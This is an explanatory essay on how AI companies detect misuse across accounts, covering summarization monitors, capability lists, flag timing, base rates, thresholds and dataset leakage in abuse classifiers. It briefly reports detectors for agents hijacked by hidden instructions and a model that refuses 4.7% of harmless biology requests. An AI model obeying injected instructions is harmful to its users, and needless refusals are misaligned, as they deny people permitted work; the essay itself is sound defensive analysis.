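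The system flags the account after the third session, although no single session supplied more than half of the parts. The person worked on the login page twice, but the second time did not change the row, because 1 OR 1 is still 1. Any number of harmless sessions between these three sessions would also leave the row unchanged. If the system added the rows instead, someone who revised one page ten times would look much worse than someone who had collected three different parts.

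A reviewer can immediately understand the resulting flag, which shows that the account has three of the four parts of a phishing site. But a security firm that a bank hired to test its staff with fake emails would produce the same row, because the list records only what an account obtained, not who gave permission.

Another weakness is that a 1 never turns back into a 0. Suppose that each month a small web design business has a 2% chance of obtaining each of the four parts for innocent reasons. The chance that it has at least three of them is below one in a thousand after three months, but about one in three after three years. A company would probably need to let old entries expire, but it would then miss the most patient misusers.

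Isak and Dressman compared the list with two alternatives on 336 scenarios, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge each time. Their buffer kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. The paper gives percentages, which match the counts below exactly if half of the scenarios were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks found, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
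| One session at a time | 75 | 3 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 121 | 7 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Capability list | 126 | 6 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The judge that read one session at a time was nearly always right when it flagged something, but it missed more than half of the attacks. The two methods that kept evidence between sessions, a list and a buffer, each found at least 46 more attacks. They differed from each other by only five attacks and one false alarm, too little to establish which is better.

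The test probably favored the list. It covered two kinds of attack, phishing and a homemade weapon, and experts had already broken both down into parts. The list would miss an attack nobody had thought to describe. The harmless scenarios also seem to have included failed attempts at the same attacks, so some of the six false alarms may have flagged accounts a company would want to review anyway.

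### Summaries of summaries

A list of parts works only for attacks that experts expect. Anthropic developed another method when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because it could not predict all the ways people would abuse this ability. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The person might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. No one can tell which from a single request, but a description of thousands of them would probably make it clear.

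The system first uses a model to summarize each interaction in a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The interaction itself may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then read all of one user's summaries and write a report that describes the kinds of use, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the use looks bad, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding on a warning or a ban.

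The model is instructed to report obviously harmful use even if it matches none of the listed harms. This led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm not on the list. Apart from activity by known testers, though, the worst behavior Sumers and colleagues had seen was some advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. If these rates held for every account, a report built from 300 summaries would draw on about 12 inaccurate ones. The researchers call the reports highly reliable but give no figure for them. An accurate summary can also leave out the detail that mattered. For example, twelve summaries that each read "wrote to a prospective tenant about a deposit" would fit the honest rental agency and the rental scam equally well.

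Clio, another Anthropic system, finds patterns across conversations from many accounts. A model summarizes each conversation, and the system converts the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. A standard clustering algorithm then groups nearby embeddings. A model gives each group a title and a short description, and combines small groups into larger ones that staff can browse.

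In one case, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Several of the abusers Clio found had varied their wording enough to evade a search for identical text. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case, since it looks for patterns shared by many conversations. They also do not ban anyone automatically for appearing in a group, because some members may be innocent.

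Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) that Clio, hierarchical summarization and ordinary classifiers together helped it detect, investigate and ban the accounts in its case studies. One account was improving tools for collecting leaked passwords to security cameras, work that Anthropic says could be legitimate in another context. The cases are evidence that investigators find summaries useful, but Anthropic gives no detection rate, as with the distillation campaigns.

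### Whether the flag comes in time

An AUC calculated from complete histories doesn't distinguish a flag raised before the harm from one raised long afterwards. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured timing separately. They built about 6,200 transcripts of an assistant working with software tools. They marked a window in each harmful transcript that opens when the assistant first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor received credit only if its first flag fell inside the window.

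Several monitors had an AUC of about 0.95 on tasks that a user had split into harmless-looking requests. At a false positive rate of up to 10%, the two with the best timing flagged 93% and 94% of the harmful transcripts, but first flagged them inside the window in only 50% and 43%. The monitor with the highest AUC, 0.96, was one of the worst for timing, with its first flag inside the window in just 17%.

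Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues read a sample of 21 and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, while one came before anything harmful had appeared. Most of the models that the researchers used as monitors also each flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step.

Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what happens next. If the flag ends the conversation, it may punish someone for innocent preparation. If it only adds the account to a reviewer's queue, a few days' warning could be valuable, and the reviewer can reasonably be told about a refused request. A late flag is harder to excuse because nobody can take back data once it has been stolen.

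Yan and colleagues found the opposite problem in filters that judge each turn separately. On average, these filters flagged the conversation 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the model had complied. SafeDream flagged it 1.06 to 1.20 turns before, with false positive rates of 7% to 8%. Most of this lead came from a component that simulates how the conversation might continue, while the running total mainly prevented false alarms. The two studies disagree partly because Yan and colleagues score earlier warnings as better, while Pramod and colleagues give no credit for a flag before the first harmful step.

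Both studies concern single conversations, and Pramod and colleagues' transcripts are synthetic. Language models labeled where each window opened, and two models given the same 40 transcripts marked the same message in only 67.5% of them. For an account, the equivalent window might last for weeks. A capability list at least makes the choice of when to flag explicit. A 50% threshold would flag the fake bank's account after the second session, when the person had a login page and an email, while a 100% threshold would flag it only after they had everything they needed.

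### Storage, computing and privacy

| Method | What the company keeps for each account | What a model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Average, maximum or running total | A few numbers | Each message once |
| Window | The latest messages | The window, again and again |
| Buffer | The 20 to 50 most suspicious messages | Each message once, and the buffer repeatedly |
| Capability list | A row of zeros and ones | The assistant's answers, once per session |
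| Hierarchical summaries | A few hundred tokens per interaction | Each interaction once, and all the summaries for each report |

All of these need little storage, but the amount of computation varies widely. Pramod and colleagues point out that the computation needed to reread a whole history at every step grows roughly with the square of its length. Suppose an account has 400 messages of 500 tokens each. Reading every message once means processing 200,000 tokens. Rereading everything each time a message arrives means processing about 40 million, or 200 times as many. Rereading a 30-message buffer each time takes about 6 million.

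Brown and colleagues call their buffer relatively inexpensive because it needs one extra model call per query, but that would be a large expense for a service with many millions of users. The company could avoid most of it by calling the second model only when a new message enters the buffer. If suspicious messages arrive in random order, this happens for about 107 of 400 messages, and the total falls to about 1.6 million tokens.

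The order of messages in the buffer also affects how much computation is needed, because a model can reuse earlier computation if a new prompt begins with the same text as the last one. Brown and colleagues put the most harmful message first, so when a new message goes to the top, the model has to process everything again. Azarafrooz therefore proposes judging these systems partly by how stable the start of the buffer remains.

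Summaries can be inexpensive. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that rate, a service could summarize ten million conversations a day for about $4,900.

The harm to privacy is harder to measure. A buffer is a permanent file of the most alarming things a person has written, without the conversations that might explain them. A novelist's or nurse's buffer could be both disturbing and misleading. Summaries can be just as revealing as the original conversations, so Anthropic's hierarchical summaries have the same access restrictions.

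For general research, Clio discards small groups and has a model check the descriptions for private details. Anthropic skips both steps when it uses Clio to look for abuse, because investigators need to trace a group back to its accounts. It limits access to these results to a small number of authorized staff. The general research version may still leak private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted in a local copy of the system.

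A capability list reveals the least, since a row for 100 parts takes only 13 bytes and contains none of the person's words. But if the company has deleted the conversations behind it, nobody can check whether a part was marked 1 by mistake. A customer appealing a ban could learn that the account had three parts of a phishing site, but could not show that one of them was a login page for the customer's own shop.

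## From AUC to the number of innocent accounts flagged

However a company combines an account's conversations into a score, it has to decide how high a score justifies acting. The AUC is little help here because it is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and a company with many millions of customers could only use the first percent or so of that range. Two classifiers with the same AUC can perform very differently at those low rates.

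### Precision from three numbers

Suppose a service has N accounts and a share π of them belong to misusers, so π is the prevalence. If the classifier has recall R and false positive rate F, it correctly flags R × π × N accounts and wrongly flags F × (1 − π) × N. In the formula for precision, N cancels out:

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

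correct flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) × R/F

If one account in 1,000 belongs to a misuser, π/(1 − π) is 1/999. For half of the flags to be correct, recall must be 999 times the false positive rate. To meet that target, a classifier with 50% recall could wrongly flag only about one ordinary account in 2,000.

People easily forget prevalence when they judge a test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for false citations in research papers, gives an example. If 2% of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine. At that rate, fewer than 3% of the flags from some of the more aggressive models would be correct, even though those models detected at least 89% of the false citations.

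### A service with 100 million accounts

A hypothetical service has 100 million accounts, and one in 1,000 belongs to a misuser, which makes 100,000 misusers and 99.9 million ordinary users. Both groups' scores follow bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, and the misusers' average is d standard deviations higher.

The AUC then depends only on d. If you draw one misuser and one ordinary user at random, the difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

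AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Chatzakou and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.907, which corresponds to a d of about 1.87.

To wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary users, the company has to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. That threshold is 0.46 standard deviations above the misusers' average, so about 32% of misusers score above it. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

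| AUC | False positive rate | Recall | Misusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.907 | 1% | 32% | 32,000 | 999,000 | 3% |
| 0.907 | 0.1% | 11% | 11,000 | 99,900 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.1% | 22% | 22,000 | 99,900 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 58% | 58,000 | 99,900 | 37% |

With an AUC of 0.907 and a false positive rate of 1%, the company would flag nearly a million innocent accounts and still miss two-thirds of the misusers. Even with an AUC of 0.99, most of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Raising the threshold further would improve precision, but the classifier would soon catch almost no misusers. At an AUC of 0.907, recall would have to fall to about 0.6% for half the flags to be correct.

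### The same AUC with a different shape

These figures assume that misusers' scores are as spread out as everyone else's. If misusers' scores were twice as spread out, perhaps because some misusers are blatant and others careful, recall would be 47% instead of 11% at the same AUC of 0.907 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If they were half as spread out, recall would be 0.06%, or about 60 of the 100,000 misusers. A company can't tell from the AUC alone which of these classifiers it has.

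Real detectors sometimes fit the equal-spread model well. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that hidden instructions had taken it over. One detector, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.879 and a false positive rate of 19.2%. The equal-spread model predicts a recall of 78% for it, and the measured recall was 77%. For a small neural network with an AUC of 0.936 and a false positive rate of 4.5%, the predicted and measured recall were both about 68%. But these results don't show that the equal-spread model works at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where a few unusual accounts can change the result.

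The same study also shows that two detectors can have nearly the same AUC but very different false positive rates. AlignmentCheck prompts a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that its user did not set. On one benchmark, its AUC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Using the prompt's own rule for raising an alert, both versions found close to 90% of the hijacked runs, but the Llama version flagged 17.3% of the harmless runs and the Claude version only 3.8%. If 2% of runs were hijacked, precision would be 9.6% for Llama and 32% for Claude. The 3.8% is imprecise because it represents only about 15 of the benchmark's 392 harmless runs, but the gap between the two versions is too large to be due to chance.

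### How a rich sample flatters a classifier

Bullies and aggressors made up about 8% of the labeled accounts in *Mean Birds*. If the invented service had the same prevalence, the same classifier's precision at a false positive rate of 1% would be about 74% instead of 3%. A researcher could accurately report 74% for the sample, but a company that expected the same precision among its own customers would greatly overestimate it.

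Chatzakou and colleagues considered 8% representative because two earlier studies of other sites had found 7% and 9% of users misbehaving. Their data suggest a lower figure for Twitter as a whole, since nearly all the abusive accounts came from the Gamergate sample and fewer than 1% of accounts in the random sample were abusive. If 0.8% of accounts were abusive, precision in the example would be about 20%.

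*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a monitor can predict a model's unethical actions, also assumes a prevalence of 8%. It adjusts precision to this rate and counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. This is better than reporting results for an evenly balanced test set, but the invented service would need a stricter standard. A monitor that just met both conditions would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a misuser, the monitor's precision would be under 3%.

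Many studies make no such adjustment. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or faulty agents. In test samples that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied this proportion. In their own experiment, the logistic regression raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one when 2% of sessions were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

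The false positive rate also depends on which harmless examples are used in the test. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of plainly harmless sessions, but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% with the plainly harmless sessions and 3.9% with the hard negatives. An AI company would see a similar rise in false positives if it tested a hacking classifier on people asking for recipes and then applied it to security researchers. It should therefore draw the ordinary test accounts at random from its own customers and report the false positive rate separately for groups such as security professionals.

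### Scoring the same people every week

So far the company has scored each account once, but it would probably rescore its customers as they sent more messages. Suppose it does so every week, at a false positive rate of 0.1% each time. If the mistakes were independent, an ordinary user's chance of at least one false flag in a year would be

1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 5.1%

Over the year, the company would flag about 5.1 million innocent accounts, 51 times as many as in a single week. It would also flag nearly every misuser at least once, since each would have 52 chances to score above the threshold. Even so, fewer than 2% of the accounts it flagged during the year would belong to misusers.

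The same harmless subjects, such as Dungeons & Dragons, tend to cause false flags repeatedly, so the mistakes would not be independent. If the same 0.1% of ordinary users were flagged every week, the yearly total of innocent accounts flagged would stay at 99,900. The true number lies between that and the total for independent mistakes, and depends on how much each person's score varies. Misusers' scores would also be similar from week to week, so the company couldn't count on catching nearly all of them.

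Instead, a company could decide how many innocent people it is willing to flag in a year and work backward to a threshold. If mistakes are independent from week to week, keeping the yearly rate at 0.1% requires a weekly rate of about 0.002%. The company can avoid assuming independence by replaying the past year of activity from ordinary accounts and choosing the threshold that would have flagged 0.1% of them at least once. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses this approach for a monitor that watches a stream of traffic for attacks, replaying streams without any change in behavior and setting the threshold to allow a false alarm in up to 30% of them. The monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 90 other clean streams, or about 16%, and detected all 100 streams that contained attacks. An allowance of 30% would be far too high for customers' accounts, but the method also works with a smaller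 one.

### Figures from AI companies

The most useful published figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During development, the researchers set thresholds so that the classifiers would flag 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In a trial on Anthropic's live traffic, the finished system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

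A flag rate includes correct flags, but since nearly all exchanges are harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. That is low for a single exchange, but the chance of a false flag grows with the number of exchanges on an account. If the flags fell at random, a user with 400 exchanges would have an 18% chance of at least one, down from 78% with the older system. A flag here only blocks an answer, so false positives matter less than they would if the company counted each flag against the account.

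OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs. This figure measures how often the model gives a forbidden answer, not the share of accounts that are abusive. A harasser whom the model always refused would add no violations, and one persistent user who found a way around the refusals could add hundreds.

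OpenAI asked people to attack the safeguards on its later model, GPT-5.6, and reports an early recall of 93.5% on their key prompts. Recall is hard to interpret on its own, since a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more informative because it includes a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, that measured both false positives and false negatives.

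| Model with safeguards | Dangerous biology requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Precision if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 2% |

The last column is calculated with the formula above. GPT-6 Astra refuses more of the dangerous requests, but a smaller share of its refusals is justified. It could still be the better choice, since a needless refusal wastes some of a biologist's time, while a single dangerous answer might lead to many deaths. The harmless requests in such a test are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so precision in real use may be higher.

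All of these figures count requests, answers or exchanges, so they don't show how many accounts belong to misusers or how often a company wrongly flags an account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* is more relevant because it explains that customers can temporarily lose access to a model when suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI expects this to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but on a service of that size, that could be a few customers or a great many.

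### What to report instead

AUC is still a sensible way to compare models before anyone has chosen a threshold or measured prevalence. If one model has higher recall than another at every false positive rate, it will also have higher precision at any given recall, however rare misuse is. But if the models' ROC curves cross, the one with the higher AUC may have lower recall at the low false positive rates a company needs.

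A low false positive rate can matter more than better overall performance. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images. A combination of detectors looked better than a single detector in the main results, but its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images were AI-generated, precision would be 57% for the single detector and 13% for the combination.

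A company could avoid this mistake by reporting recall at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Pramod and colleagues also fix the false positive rate and report recall instead of F1, because F1 changes with prevalence and misuse is much more common in their benchmark than in real life. Their false positive limit of 10% suits a benchmark with a few thousand transcripts, but on the invented service it would mean flagging ten million innocent accounts.

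Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of ordinary accounts. Among the 787 normal users in *Mean Birds*, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean less than one person wrongly flagged. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested, which looks at the words in the record, flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its actual false positive rate could still be about 0.4%. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, its precision would then be only 15%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need to test about 3,000 ordinary accounts without a single false flag.

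The partial AUC covers a range of low false positive rates instead of a single one. It is the area under the ROC curve from 0 up to a chosen limit, and dividing it by that limit gives the average recall over the range. For the invented classifier with an AUC of 0.907, the average recall at false positive rates between 0 and 0.1% is about 7%. A reader would be much less likely to be overoptimistic about this number than about 0.907.

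A precision-recall curve shows what precision the company would get at each level of recall. It therefore shows what share of flags would be false, but it is only valid for one prevalence, so the company has to redraw it for its own. In the hijacking study, the area under this curve for the logistic regression was 0.52 when 10% of sessions were attacks, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%, while the model's AUC stayed at 0.879.

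The precision-recall curve is more useful than the area under it. Many researchers recommend the area whenever one class is rare, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is not generally better than the AUC and shows that it can favor improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. If a company had confirmed more misuse in one country than in others, choosing models by this area could favor the model that best sorted that country's accounts, even if it did worse for everyone else.

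Companies should also report calibration, meaning whether scores can be read as probabilities. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the accounts it scores at 0.3 belong to misusers. A classifier trained on a sample rich in abuse will give scores that are far too high on a service where abuse is rare. If the accounts in each group are otherwise alike, the company can correct this by changing the odds:

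new odds = old odds × (real prevalence odds / training prevalence odds)

Suppose a classifier trained on accounts of which 8% were abusive gives an account a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The prevalence odds were 8/92 in training but are 1/999 on the service, so the corrected odds are about 0.046, a probability of 4.4%. A reviewer who saw "80%" would probably approach the account very differently from one who saw "4.4%".

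If one reviewer can read 50 accounts a day, the 111,000 flags at a false positive rate of 0.1% would take about 2,200 days to review, and five of each day's 50 accounts would belong to misusers. At 1%, the work would take more than 20,000 days, and the reviewer would find fewer than two misusers a day. People who nearly always see innocent accounts may start dismissing cases without reading them carefully. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors that ask a human to approve an AI agent's actions, calls this risk "approval fatigue".

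### Setting the threshold from review capacity

Software often defaults to a threshold of 0.5, which is arbitrary. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested safety filters on Southeast Asian languages and cultures and found that two of the filters, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1.

The simplest alternative starts with the number of accounts that people can review. Suppose the invented company has 20 reviewers who each read 50 accounts a day for 20 days a month, or 20,000 accounts a month. It can rank its customers by score and send the top 20,000 to the reviewers. With an AUC of 0.907, about 4,200 of those accounts would belong to misusers and 15,800 would be innocent. Precision would be a tolerable 21%, but recall would be only 4%.

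This method keeps the queue manageable, but the number of reviewers determines how much misuse the company tolerates. The company would read 20,000 people's conversations whether the number of misusers doubled or fell almost to zero. It should at least check periodically whether the accounts just below the cutoff include many misusers.

A second automatic check can make better use of the same reviewers. In Anthropic's weapons safeguards, a first classifier that uses little compute checks everything, and a more accurate one checks only what the first one flags. Anthropic explains that the first can tolerate more false positives because it passes exchanges on instead of refusing them. Cunningham and colleagues tested one version in which it passed on about 10% of traffic.

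The invented company could do the same with accounts. At a false positive rate of 10%, the first classifier would send 72% of misusers to the second. Suppose the second also has an AUC of 0.907, uses different evidence and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary accounts it sees. Together they would flag 0.1% of ordinary accounts and 23% of misusers, about twice the recall of one classifier at the same false positive rate. This requires the two to make independent mistakes, and the second would add much less if both relied on the same alarming words.

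### Setting the threshold from costs

A better starting point is how much harm each mistake does. Suppose missing a misuser costs M and wrongly acting against an innocent person costs W, in whatever units the company likes. If an account has a calibrated probability p of belonging to a misuser, leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Acting is the better choice when

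p > W / (W + M)

The table below applies this rule to the 100 million accounts, assuming an AUC of 0.907 and an equal spread of scores among misusers and innocent accounts. The minor misuse might be fake product reviews, which one account in 100 produces. The catastrophic misuse might be work on a biological weapon, which 100 people do. The cost ratios are invented.

| Misuse | Action | Relative cost of mistakes | Act if p is above | Innocent accounts affected | Misusers affected |
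|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Suspension | Wrong suspension is 10 times as bad as a miss | 91% | 190 | 3,000 of 1,000,000 |
| Minor | Warning | Miss is 10 times as bad as a wrong warning | 9% | 1.5 million | 386,000 of 1,000,000 |
| Catastrophic | Human review | Miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless review | 0.01% | 34,000 | 6 of 100 |
| Catastrophic | Human review | Miss is 1,000,000 times as bad as a needless review | 0.0001% | 17.5 million | 83 of 100 |

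For minor misuse, the company should suspend hardly anyone on the score alone, but it can send warnings much more freely. The second row probably underestimates how annoying an undeserved warning is, since a company that sent 1.5 million of them would soon receive complaints.

For catastrophic misuse, following the rule would mean investigating people who are almost certainly innocent. At the higher cost ratio, reviewers would have to read the accounts of 17.5 million innocent people to find 83 dangerous ones. No company could do this, and the loss of privacy would be enormous. A million-to-one ratio may well be right for a weapon that could kill thousands, so the problem is the classifier, which is too weak to pick out 100 people among 100 million.

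A company facing this problem needs better evidence, such as a tip from outside, or an action that does less harm to the innocent. For example, OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses when they come from accounts the company considers higher risk. A wrongly flagged biologist would find this frustrating, but much less so than losing the account, so the company can set a lower threshold for these refusals than for a ban.

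## Testing on new people, new sources and later months

The precision figures in the last section assume that the classifier's AUC is accurate. But a measured AUC can be too high even if nobody tries to evade the classifier, because the test accounts may resemble the training accounts more closely than next month's accounts will. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, mostly by repeating published tests with one thing changed. Much of their work concerns single posts, prompts or apps, so it is more useful for predicting what kinds of errors to expect with accounts than how large they will be.

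### The same people in training and test

By 2018, two research groups had reported hate speech detectors with F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-ran both with the original code and got nearly the same scores. Both detectors were trained on a popular collection of about 16,000 tweets, which Waseem and Hovy had labeled racist, sexist or neither.

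In both tests, information about the test tweets leaked into training. Badjatiya and colleagues' detector represented words as numerical codes that it had learned from the whole collection, including the labels of the tweets it was later tested on. Agrawal and Awekar had too few hateful tweets, so they put three copies of each into the collection and then divided it into training and test sets. If 85% of the tweets go into training, a hateful tweet in the test set has a 1 − 0.15² ≈ 98% chance of having at least one copy in the training set. A program that only memorized the hateful tweets in the training set would therefore find nearly all of those in the test set.

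Fixing these leaks lowered each detector's score by 15 to 20 points. The scores were still too high, because one person had written 44% of the sexist tweets and another had written 96% of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that only recognized those two people's tweets would get an F1 of 87%. They then split the data so that no person's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets.

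| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues, F1 | Agrawal and Awekar, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leak fixed | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author on both sides | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| No author on both sides, more varied authors | 78.4 | 75.8 |

The last two rows use two classes, hateful and not hateful, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first two. But the detectors in the third row did very badly by any standard, finding only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets by people they had not seen before.

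For the last row, Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per person in each class and added hateful tweets from another collection. The new training set had about half as many tweets, from a wider range of people. When the detectors were trained on it and tested on a separate collection, their F1 scores for hateful tweets were 53 and 62, compared with about 21 after training on the original tweets. Including more people seems to have helped more than including more tweets, although the added tweets may also have been more similar to those in the new test.

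Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, tested something closer to an account-level classifier. They gave a corrected version of Badjatiya and colleagues' detector each author's 20 latest tweets along with the tweet to be classified. When Waseem and Hovy's tweets were split at random into training and test sets, adding this history raised F1 for sexism from 70.7 to 81.9. When the tweets were split by author, so that no one appeared in both sets, it raised F1 only from 37.8 to 40.8. Most of the gain on the random split therefore probably came from recognizing people who were already in the training set.

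Splitting the data by author made little difference in a second collection, where 566 people wrote 1,118 hateful tweets. The problem of the same person appearing in both training and test data is worst when a few people produce most of the abuse, which may well be the case on an AI service. A classifier with one row per account avoids the simplest version of this problem. But if a company scores its customers every week and treats each week as a separate example, the same person will appear dozens of times on both sides of a random split.

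### Samples unlike the service

Researchers studying abuse seldom label random posts because so few are hateful. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted on September 21, 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators read every tweet and labeled 0.7% hateful on average.

The researchers then ran publicly available detectors on three kinds of test and measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of cases designed to probe known difficulties, 40% on the collections that academics had built, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

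Part of this gap arises because hateful tweets are rarer among the random tweets. A detector that found half of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would have a precision of 83% in Waseem and Hovy's collection, where about a third of the tweets are hateful, and 7% on the random tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues also found mistakes that rarity doesn't explain. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, such as ordinary insults. Other false positives quoted someone else's hate speech to discuss it. The detectors often missed hatred based on politics, which was common on Twitter but scarce in the academic collections. They did better in languages and countries where the targets of hate in the academic collections more closely matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labeled data had no significant effect.

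To catch more than 80% of the hate, reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English means about 5.1 million a day. Newer detectors may require less human review, since the two language models in the study had only 8 billion parameters each. Some results are also uncertain because the samples contained so little hate, with only 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan sample.

A classifier can even learn a sentence pattern from data collected through a narrow search. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, studied tweets collected by searching Twitter for a named group followed by a verb with a negative meaning, as in "women blab". Three simple classifiers trained on these tweets had F1 scores between 71 and 74 on other tweets from the same collection. On tweets from a collection gathered in a different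 way, F1 fell by between 15 and 21 points.

Some of the new tweets attacked groups that the first collection did not cover, so the researchers checked the familiar groups separately. Scores on those groups were only 1 to 7 points better. When the researchers added a fifth of the new tweets to the training set, two of the three classifiers recovered to about 71. The new tweets were therefore not inherently much harder to classify, though different people had labeled the two collections and may have disagreed about what counts as hate.

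The Gamergate corpus probably has the same weakness, since nearly all of its abusive accounts came from a hashtag search. A fairer test would be to train a classifier on those accounts and check whether it can find bullies among people arguing about something else. An AI company could make the same mistake by searching its logs for "phishing" and labeling the results. Its classifier would be good at finding people who use the word, many of whom teach office workers to spot fake emails.

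### Learning where the examples came from

When the abusive and ordinary examples come from different sources, a classifier can succeed by recognizing the source. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found that a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy in one of the most widely used Twitter bot datasets. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the human accounts had come from an earlier project on natural disasters.

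Hays and colleagues then trained random forests on nine of ten collections and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each collection. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans labeled correctly, so guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy was between 52% and 62% in seven tests. It ranged from 77% to 84% in the other three, but those collections had accounts or collection methods in common with the training data. *Social Bots* (2023) describes a similar problem with Botometer, a popular bot detector, whose AUC was often much lower when the training and test collections differed.

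Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested whether a classifier could detect malicious prompts to AI models when the prompts came from collections left out of its training. The benchmark contained about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 collections. The classifier read a language model's internal activity while the model processed each prompt. Its AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the whole collection being tested was left out of training. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

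Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognizing the collection often revealed whether a prompt was malicious. A second classifier identified the right collection 96.6% of the time. This may not fully explain the gap, because accuracy also fell in collections that mixed the two kinds of prompt, and removing 14 features that depended on particular collections hardly changed the AUC. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that those features caused the gap.

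For a company, the classifier's false positive rate on unfamiliar sources is more worrying than its AUC. The benchmark includes emails from the energy company Enron as examples of harmless text. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training set included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. A company that sets its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% might see that rate rise many times over when a new kind of customer signs up.

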